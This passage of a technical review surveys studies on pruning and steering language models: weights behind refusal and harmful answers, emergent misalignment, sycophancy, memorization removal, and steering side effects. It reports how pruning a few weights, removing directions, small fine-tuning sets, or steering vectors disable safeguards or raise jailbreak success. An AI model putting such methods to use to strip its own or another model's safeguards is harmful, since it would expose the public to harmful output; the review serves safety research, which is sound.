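### The weights that support refusal

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the safeguards of Llama-2-chat. They scored weights on the model's refusals of 420 harmful requests, using absolute values, and excluded weights that mattered for ordinary instructions. Zeroing fewer than 3% of the weights made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six language tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%.

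Zeroing the top-scoring weights without the exclusion step also destroyed the safeguards, but it lowered accuracy to about 35%. Guessing would score about 38%, because three of the six tests offer two options and the others four, so the model had lost nearly everything the tests measure. A fall from 58% to 50% would erase more than a third of the margin over guessing, so a model that stays above 50% may still have lost substantial ability.

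Wei and colleagues separated refusal from ordinary instruction-following more cleanly by removing directions instead of individual weights. In each weight matrix, they took the six output directions most important for refusal and removed only the parts at right angles to the 96 directions most important for ordinary instructions. The model then complied with 71% of harmful requests in normal use and with more than 90% under two kinds of attack, while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

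This kind of separability is bad for developers because it makes the safeguard easy to remove. Protecting the weights the safeguard depends on doesn't help much. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50 harmless instructions, which is known to weaken safeguards, and it then complied with 91% of harmful requests. When they froze two thirds of the weights, starting with those most important for refusal, it still complied with 85%. Fine-tuning evidently weakened the safeguard by changing the remaining weights.

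### The weights that support harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once its refusal has failed. They scored weights on harmful answers from jailbroken versions of each model and kept the sign of the score, so they pruned only weights that helped to produce those answers. To choose which weights to protect, they scored weights on ordinary instructions and ignored the sign, because a large effect in either direction might matter.

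They pruned about 0.0005–0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. They then tested the models on a separate set of requests about malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers with specific, relevant detail.

Pruning reduced harmfulness under all eight jailbreaks that Orgad and colleagues used to measure it, but by very different amounts. In one multilingual test, three models had average harmfulness scores between 0.15 and 0.34 before pruning and 0.002 or less after. The hardest test disabled refusal and supplied the start of the harmful answer. In that test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.67 to 0.35, while the pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.13 and 0.46. So pruning weakened the ability to write harmful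 answers even when the models couldn't refuse, but it was far from eliminating that ability in two of the three.

Pruning slightly reduced the models' general abilities, most of all instruction following. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14B Qwen model, and average scores on reasoning tests fell by four or five points.

Two controls show that the choice of weights mattered. When Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights of similar size, with the same number in each weight matrix, neither harmfulness nor general ability changed noticeably. Pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness less than pruning the top-ranked ones, and in Llama it also damaged instruction following more.

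Pruning the weights for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, pruning weights chosen only from malware examples substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues had removed any example that belonged to both the training and test categories, so shared examples can't explain the result. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably, but their overlap with the weights for trivia questions was close to zero.

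These few weights are spread over several layers. For refusal, pruning within five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as pruning throughout the model. For harmful answers, pruning within any single quarter of the layers wasn't enough in any model, and in the two Qwen models even half the layers weren't enough. The weights are necessary but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only them can't write at all.

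### Why alignment training may make harm more separable

Orgad and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse harmful requests concentrates its ability to write harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights. The clearest evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from every stage of training. The table shows how far pruning could reduce harmfulness while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points. In both columns, an attack wrote the beginning of the model's answer.

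| OLMo-3-7B after | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37% | not tested |
| Further pretraining | 46% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning seems to work mainly by making the model refuse more, because disabling refusal halves the effect. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor better answers over worse ones, most of the effect remains when refusal is disabled. The test requests came from the same collection as the pruning data, so these results are likely to be more favorable than results on new requests.

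Other models fit the pattern. Within the same five-point limit, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only 48% in the pretrained one. With refusal disabled, it reduced harmfulness by only 12% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. The pretrained Qwen models seem to be an exception, with reductions of over 93%, but they already refused many requests, perhaps because their pretraining data included examples of refusals. These comparisons don't isolate the cause, because each later OLMo checkpoint has also had more training of every kind. A controlled test would give two copies of a model the same amount of training but include safety training for only one.

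Separability also increased with model size. Among Qwen2.5 models, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, but with a significant tradeoff, and the separation was best at 14 and 32 billion. The pruning settings are consistent with this trend. For the 8B Llama model, they started from the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers and excluded any that also ranked among the top 0.07% for ordinary instructions. If they ended up pruning no more than 0.001%, this step must have removed at least three quarters of the candidates. For the 32B Qwen model, they started from only 0.0007%, so the exclusion step cannot have removed as much as a third. But greater size doesn't guarantee a better result, since the 32B model also kept more harmful ability than any other model in the hardest test.

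### What pruning damaged and what it left

The same method did not work on factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights most important for answering trivia questions, the models' ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to their trivia accuracy. This shows that the method can't separate every pair of abilities, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Harmful answers score higher when they contain specific information, so a model that has lost many facts should score lower even if the two abilities use different weights. Factual knowledge in general is also a much broader target than a chosen set of facts. The result is still a relevant warning about hazardous knowledge, which consists largely of facts.

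Pruning also made the models too cautious, and standard benchmarks would not detect most of this damage. Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some requests that models learn to refuse. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models rarely refused, but after pruning, the 14B version apologized before helping in 73% of its answers.

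Pruning damaged the models' understanding of harm less than their ability to cause it. The pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, but their explanations were mostly still good when Orgad and colleagues wrote the start of the answer for them. The average rating of Llama's explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, and the average for the 14B Qwen model fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2% before pruning. Pruning for refusal had the opposite effect on refusal and harmful answers, so the two show a double dissociation.

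Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers. Thirty examples can't teach a model the contents of answers on many other topics, so even without a data-filtered model for comparison, we can infer that most of the knowledge must have survived pruning. But the recovery was incomplete. Some answers from the retrained models had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful guide but no usable content, and another grader, which scored answers for practical usefulness, rated the pruned models lower than the unpruned ones.

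These results support the location claim and much of the preservation claim for harmful answers in large, aligned models. They don't support the removal claim, because 30 examples are a very low barrier for anyone who has the weights.

### Pruning before harmful fine-tuning

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may suggest stealing from one's husband when asked about marriage problems. Pruning can reduce this spread without stopping the model from learning the narrow behavior.

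Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, and scored the original model's weights on the answers that these misaligned models gave. They then pruned the original model and fine-tuned it on the same kind of data. In all three models tested, the pruned version gave fewer misaligned answers on unrelated subjects than an unpruned version given the same training. The pruned version still learned the bad advice just as well, so pruning had not simply blocked learning.

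Pruning weights chosen using one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another. Random pruning had no effect, and pruning the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, which suggests that misalignment and harmful answers depend on largely different weights. Pruning also did some damage to other abilities. For example, the 14B Qwen model's coding ability dropped significantly when Orgad and colleagues pruned weights chosen using advice about dangerous sports. A developer would also need examples of the misalignment in advance, although they needn't cover every case because pruning for one subject often works for others.

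### Sycophancy shares weights with a useful ability

The same approach gives a less encouraging result for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found a tiny set of weights whose removal greatly reduced sycophancy and left general abilities largely intact. The usual tests would count this as a clean separation, but the pruned models also became less willing to change their answers for good reasons, including when a reliable source corrected them. The weights most important for the two behaviors overlapped considerably.

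Shapira and colleagues found a possible reason in experiments without pruning. They gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer. Half the suggestions were wrong, and half corrected a mistake the model would otherwise have made. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same answer came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, they adopted it 27% and 98% of the time, respectively. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it was also much less responsive to good evidence. Telling four frontier models not to defer to the user reduced both sycophancy and responsiveness to good evidence, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two drops.

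The models adopted a source's answer more often when its stated record was better, so the overlap doesn't prove that sycophancy can't be reduced separately. A better target might be a model's excessive trust in unsupported claims, rather than its tendency to update at all. But the overlap does show that a developer has to test the useful behaviors closest to the target, because the loss barely showed up on Shapira and colleagues' general benchmarks.

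### Do safety subspaces contradict the pruning results?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Orgad and colleagues. They asked whether safety occupies its own set of directions in a model's weights, so that a developer could keep later fine-tuning from disturbing it. To find candidates, they subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions of greatest change. Let $P_k$ project onto the top $k$ of these directions. If $\Delta$ is the change from later fine-tuning, they split it into two parts:

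$$\Delta = P_k\Delta + (I-P_k)\Delta$$

Removing $P_k\Delta$ reduced both the harm from fine-tuning and what the model learned from it. If the top directions were specific to safety, the removal should have reduced the harm without losing much of the learning. The part of the change within these directions strongly affected both. For example, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics mixed with harmful examples raised its mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the change within the top half of the alignment directions gave 65% and 1.69, about a third of the gain in mathematics and two fifths of the added harm. Keeping only the change within an equal number of random directions gave less of both.

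Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different weight changes. In models that had gone through general alignment, the directions from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with those from useful fine-tuning than with those from reversing alignment. They found no distinct region for harmful prompts in the activations either.

The two studies tested different things, so they conflict less than they appear to from their titles. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the largest directions of change, whereas Orgad and colleagues looked for a small remainder after excluding everything important for ordinary tasks. This difference had a large effect in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Removing the single most important direction for refusal lowered accuracy to 38%, but removing six directions after subtracting their overlap with ordinary ability caused no measurable loss. Safety can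 therefore depend on a few separable directions even if its main directions are entangled with ordinary ability.

Model size may also contribute. Ponkshe and colleagues used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and Orgad and colleagues also found poor separation or large side effects in Qwen models in that range. But the results for DPO are still in some tension. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their weight analyses on a model trained for safety with DPO alone and again found no separate subspace, while in OLMo separability appeared most clearly at the DPO stage. Running both tests on the same large models would settle whether the difference comes from the models or the methods.

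The studies agree that pruning a few weights can weaken harmful answers, but that protecting a few weights or directions is a poor defense against further training. That training can use the same directions for harmful and useful changes, or make harmful changes through weights or directions that weren't protected.

### Which neurons take over after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied where a pruned concept reappears when a model relearns it. They fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to recognize names of people, places and organizations. They then ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names, zeroed the top half, and retrained the models on the original task.

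Pruning lowered DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034, but two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. The effect of pruning therefore isn't permanent if training on the same task continues. We can infer little from the fast recovery about whether the knowledge survived pruning, because the retraining data contained labeled place names and there was no comparison with a model that had never learned them.

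Before pruning, the neurons in DistilBERT most responsive to place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common two layers earlier. In DistilGPT2 the shift was one layer, while in GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly across layers. The neurons that relearned the concept had often responded to something similar before. One in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to a mixture that again included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". A relearned concept may therefore be harder to remove a second time, because it now shares neurons with other concepts.

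Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose. Their control also raises doubts about how well they had located the concept. In DistilGPT2, pruning the half of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. So the neurons they had identified weren't the ones that mattered most for the task.

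### Removing memorized text by loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorized text without choosing a target behavior. They used *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. A model needs very exact weights to recite a passage, so the loss on that passage curves sharply in some direction. This direction is different for each passage, and the loss on all other text is nearly flat along it.

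In an invented example with 1,000 texts, a direction that supports grammar has a curvature of 1 on every text, so its average is 1. A direction that supports one memorized passage has a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.1. Removing directions starting with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorized passages before shared skills.

To apply this, Merullo and colleagues rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

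$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad \text{curvature}_{ij}\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ measures how strongly typical inputs point along $v_j$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to outputs along $u_i$. They kept the highest-curvature parts that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the coefficients $C_{ij}$ of the rest to zero. They did this to two MLP matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B.

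The unedited model recited 99.9% of memorized passages from its training data word for word, and the edited model recited 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which Merullo and colleagues hadn't used to tune the method, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that trains on a forget set, did about as well on the training passages (6.0%), but its edited model still recited 60% of the quotations. The curvature method didn't need a forget set to make the edit, although the researchers used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

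The damage to other abilities was very uneven:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |

In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same correct reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its mathematics score dropped from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit did some general damage that the logic tests didn't detect.

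Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may compute them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Both would give low average curvature, so the method can't distinguish a memorized passage from a specialized skill. They also expect that further training could bring the memorized passages back.

Rarity in the training data seems to matter a great deal. Accuracy on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Pruning for compression can have the opposite bias. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that in a Gemma 3 model with 30% of its weights pruned by magnitude, 76% of the rarest features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent. The collateral damage therefore depends on the pruning score. Hazardous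 knowledge is presumably rare in training data, so removal by curvature might erase it, but would also damage harmless facts that are just as rare.

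## Steering vectors and their side effects

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it can succeed without removing anything, as long as the model's other behavior stays the same while the vector is applied.

### Computing a vector and adding it

The most common recipe is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA). A developer collects $N$ prompts, each with two answers, one that shows the behavior and one that shows its opposite. For sycophancy, one answer might agree with a user's mistake and the other might correct it. The developer runs the model on both versions, records the residual stream at one layer where the answer appears, and averages the differences:

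$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(p_i,y_i^+)-h(p_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is a prompt, and $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are its two answers. Both versions contain the same prompt, so its topic and wording largely cancel out. The developer then replaces $h$ with $h'=h+\alpha v$ at that layer, using a positive strength $\alpha$ for more of the behavior and a negative one for less. Developers have to find the best layer by trial. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared layers in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering worked best between about a third and a half of the way through three of them, but about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5.

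Now suppose that a later layer reads some other feature by taking the dot product with a unit direction $u$, and that $v$ also has length 1. Steering changes that readout to

$$u\cdot h' = u\cdot h+\alpha\,(u\cdot v)$$

If the steering strength is 4 and the cosine between the two directions is 0.25, the readout shifts by 1. That shift is negligible if the readout normally varies between 0 and 100, but decisive if the model refuses a request whenever the readout exceeds 0.5.

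In the earlier geometry of overlapping features, deleting a direction weakens a wanted feature only on inputs where that feature is active, whereas adding a vector shifts the readout on every input, in proportion to the steering strength. According to the formula, if steering along $v$ raises the readout along $u$, then steering along $u$ with the same strength raises the readout along $v$ by the same amount, but this symmetry often fails in real models.

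### Steering one behavior and measuring 67

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviors, such as concision, taking initiative and admitting uncertainty. They found vectors that reliably controlled about 50 of them in each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B and two sizes of Gemma 3). They then steered each behavior they could control and measured the effect on all 67.

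For each vector, they used 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to borderline-harmful requests. They tried five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text coherent, and sampled four answers at each. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. Each entry in the resulting *cross-effect matrix* is the slope of one behavior's score against the strength of another behavior's vector, averaged over the prompts.

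Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering harmful-intent detection affected 9.

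Many of these side effects reflect a single pattern, in which the model becomes either more elaborate or more terse. This pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Steering an assistant to be more concise is therefore likely to make it explain less and take less initiative. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern from the data.

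Side effects were often asymmetric. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict this difference. Raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of five variants explained 23%. Raj found a similarly weak link in 1,176 measurements on other models. Cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect of steering one behavior on another, and the size of the cosine was almost unrelated to the size of the effect.

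Ong and colleagues did better by representing the steered behavior and the affected one differently. They trained a probe $r_j$ to recognize behavior $j$ from the activations a few layers after the steering layer. They also fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts those later activations from the ones at the steering layer. The forecast for steering behavior $i$ is

$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

This is the dot product from the simple formula, with an estimate of how the layers in between change the vector. It needs only unsteered answers, about 1,300 to 2,000 per model, while measuring the full matrix took about 128,000.

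The method correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78% of the side effects in the top tenth by predicted size. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50 to 58%. Ong and colleagues' description of side effects as "remarkably forecastable" seems too strong. For newly steered behaviors, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.83 to 0.91 between two measurements of the matrix on different prompts. Looking up which behaviors usually change under steering was a better way to find the ones that would change most, but it requires having already measured the matrix. The forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but the developer still needs to run the tests.

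*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) examines behaviors that matter more directly for safety. The benchmark covers nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination and moral judgment, with 18 datasets, five steering methods and three models. Social behaviors were the most vulnerable, with a worst-case loss of 76%. Steering against refusal often impaired the models' moral judgment, and steering hallucination shifted the political views they expressed in ways that differed between models. This variation is a bigger practical problem than the worst-case loss, because a developer can't assume that a vector harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

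### The price of a stronger effect

The simple formula implies that side effects grow with strength, so comparing two methods at a single strength can mislead. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested each adjustable method across a range of strengths. They used SteerScope, their suite of 15 measures, to compare 23 methods for making two Gemma 2 models express 500 concepts in their answers. For each method, they plotted how clearly the concept came through against the average of eleven side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and other abilities.

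No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. The table shows part of the reason. It gives results for the smaller model on English prompts, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All three measures run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
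|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The last row is the plain recipe described above. A-PSR and RePS instead use trained interventions, and A-PSR also adjusts the strength for each token. RePS expressed the concept about as strongly as the prompt did, but lost more than four times as much relevance. Some loss of relevance is hard to avoid when a model has to bring up a concept the question didn't mention, but the prompted model had the same task.

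The vectors had more side effects in other languages than in English. On Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, outputs still expressed the concept about as well with most methods, but relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues compared. For the difference of means, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61, so testing the vector only in English would have missed much of the damage.

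Raj asks how strongly a developer can steer a model if its general ability may fall by only a fixed amount. Raj tested CAA on seven behaviors in four models. For each behavior and each direction (more of it or less), Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three benchmarks within a budget of one, three or five percentage points. A strength qualified only if the bottom of the 95% confidence interval stayed within the budget. If no strength qualified, Raj left the vector off. Raj then fixed the settings and repeated the tests on new questions.

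| Allowed loss | Usable settings found (of 56) | Still usable on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the one-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior on new questions, so nearly all the failures were on general ability. Some of them probably reflect noise. Suppose steering flips 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, so that true accuracy doesn't change. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.04/1500}$, or about 0.5 points, which puts the bottom of the interval about one point below the measured score, so a harmless setting would fail about half the time. Raj acknowledges that the strict budget is sensitive to this noise.

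The settings that met the three-point budget also caused damage that the protected benchmarks didn't measure. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 10 points on average, but the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and it rose more with stronger steering.

The intended effects were also less reliable when models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering moved sycophancy from 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77, as intended. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. So a vector that reduces hallucination on a multiple-choice test may slightly increase it in conversation.

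### Does steering have to weaken refusal?

More seriously, a vector with no obvious connection to safety may make a model easier to misuse. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested steering methods that stop models from refusing harmless requests. All the methods did this without reducing general ability or the refusal of plainly harmful requests, but they all made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Conversely, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

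Two papers from the same group in Munich reach different conclusions about whether developers can avoid these side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, March 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It measured *attack success*, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple jailbreaks, steering raised it by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait.

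A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering toward it would affect attack success. Steering toward sycophancy generally raised attack success, as expected, but steering toward coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Li and colleagues therefore compared each vector with the model's refusal direction, $\hat r$, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed away from $\hat r$ and fell with vectors that pointed toward it. Under one type of jailbreak, the cosine similarity between each vector and $\hat r$ explained at least 85% of the variation in attack success between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

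If the overlap with $\hat r$ caused the harm, deleting it should restore safety:

$$v^{\perp}=v-(v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

This reduced the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the deleted component. The first explanation would also account for the strong correlation. If vectors that overlap with $\hat r$ tend to overlap with the other refusal directions too, the cosine with $\hat r$ will predict the total effect even though the overlap with $\hat r$ causes only part of that effect.

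The correlation may not hold more widely. The reported statistics imply that each regression used only about nine vectors, and Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the same cosine and the measured effect on refusal in their three models. However, most of their prompts gave the model no reason to refuse, while Li and colleagues used harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, where a small shift could change whether the model refuses. The two results are therefore compatible, but a low cosine with the refusal direction isn't good evidence that a vector is safe.

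In August 2026, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, kept the idea of deleting one direction from the vector but let training choose the direction. Their method, CAST, solves the problem

$$\min_{\hat r}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{effect}}\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{false refusal}}\le 0$$

The safety loss is high when the steered model refuses harmful requests less than the unsteered one does. The first constraint keeps the answers on relevant prompts close to those that the original vector produced, and the second stops the model from refusing more harmless requests. Li and Kasneci tested three behaviors (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) under seven conditions, including three kinds of attack that CAST had not seen in training. These are the average rates of attack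 success:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Usual refusal direction deleted | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction deleted (CAST) | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Deleting the usual refusal direction undid 13 to 45% of the harm, which fits the March results. CAST undid nearly all of the harm or more than offset it. The corrected vectors kept between 88% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 113% (Llama) of their intended effect on average. Compared with the original vectors, they raised refusals of harmless requests by at most about four percentage points, even on questions that only sound dangerous.

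Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable. Their results show that a developer can often fix the vector, which matters more in practice, but it's less clear that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part. If it did, that part should have strengthened refusal when the researchers steered in the opposite direction, and removing it should have raised attack success back toward the unsteered level. In Qwen2.5-7B, attack success often fell further instead. Under one attack, reverse steering at full strength lowered attack success by 10 points with the original vector and 29 points with the corrected one. The safety loss rewards any additional refusal of harmful requests, so training may have produced a vector that makes the model more cautious in both directions.

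The constraints were also essential. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, CAST kept the rise in attack success to 1.6 points, down from 18.4, and preserved the intended effect. Without the constraint on false refusals, false refusals rose by 13 points. Without the constraint on the effect, the vector reduced the behavior it was supposed to increase. Without either, the model refused half of the harmless requests. Deleting more directions helped little. In a test on power-seeking in Qwen2.5-7B, deleting two lowered attack success by 8.7 points instead of 6.8, but cut the intended effect by more than half.

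The two papers therefore differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Both found that the standard refusal direction accounts for only part of the harm. The March paper presents a trade-off between control and safety, and the August paper shows that a better choice of direction removes most of that trade-off for three easily steered behaviors. However, CAST needs examples of the side effect it has to prevent, and refusal is only one of the many behaviors that a vector can change. Protecting all of them would presumably take many more constraints, and each would leave less room for the intended effect.

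### What steering can and can't reach

Even a vector with a strong effect may change how a model tends to write without changing its factual knowledge. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 targets and compared the results with prompting. On a 100-point scale, steering slightly outperformed prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviors such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored far lower (51.4 against 89.1). A vector can make a model sound more anxious, but imitating Curie requires facts about her life, and adding one direction doesn't seem to bring those facts into the answer.

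As steering strength increased, most traits became more pronounced up to a moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell steadily. Average coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting, though the steering average seems to include strengths well beyond the useful range. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, which may not suit every target.

Suppression seems to work at the same level. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that Gemma 3 stopped producing French when researchers suppressed a single French-specific feature, but it could still understand French, and its MMLU score held up. Similarly, the pruned models could no longer write harmful answers but could still explain why something was harmful. This result is almost ideal for a developer who only wants answers in English, because the effect is precise and there is little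 collateral damage. Suppression would be a poor way to remove hazardous knowledge, because a model that still understands the material could probably use it in some other form.

Side effects can also depend on a model's training data in ways that its current behavior doesn't reveal. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. Another studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and a third loves owls and acacia trees. After this training, the model showed almost no sign of these habits.

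Hahm and colleagues then computed a steering vector for the first habit of each pair and added it to the model. At the best layers and strengths, the second habit appeared in 60 to 90% of answers. For example, steering toward the rubber-duck style made the model discourage friendships. Similar steering had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, so the training had created the link. The percentages are the best results from a search over many settings, apparently with only ten answers per setting, and the effect appeared only within limited ranges. The comparison between the two models is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

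To test whether overlap between the two directions explained this, Hahm and colleagues removed the second habit's direction from the first habit's vector. Under the simple formula, this should have left the second readout unchanged, but the second habit still appeared in up to 60 to 80% of answers. Later layers may connect the two habits, or the direction the researchers extracted may have missed part of the second habit. Either way, making two vectors perpendicular doesn't guarantee that the behaviors they steer are independent.

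Prompting and fine-tuning exposed the same links. When prompted to show the first habit, the trained model also showed the second in 45 to 56% of answers, and fine-tuning it on the first habit had a similar effect. Links could also form between habits that no document mentioned together. When a second set of documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, fine-tuning the model on the rubber-duck style alone led it to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. Unlearning the second habit with NPO before fine-tuning kept it from emerging afterward, but Hahm and colleagues could do this only because they already knew which habit to unlearn.

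## Training models so that a capability can be removed

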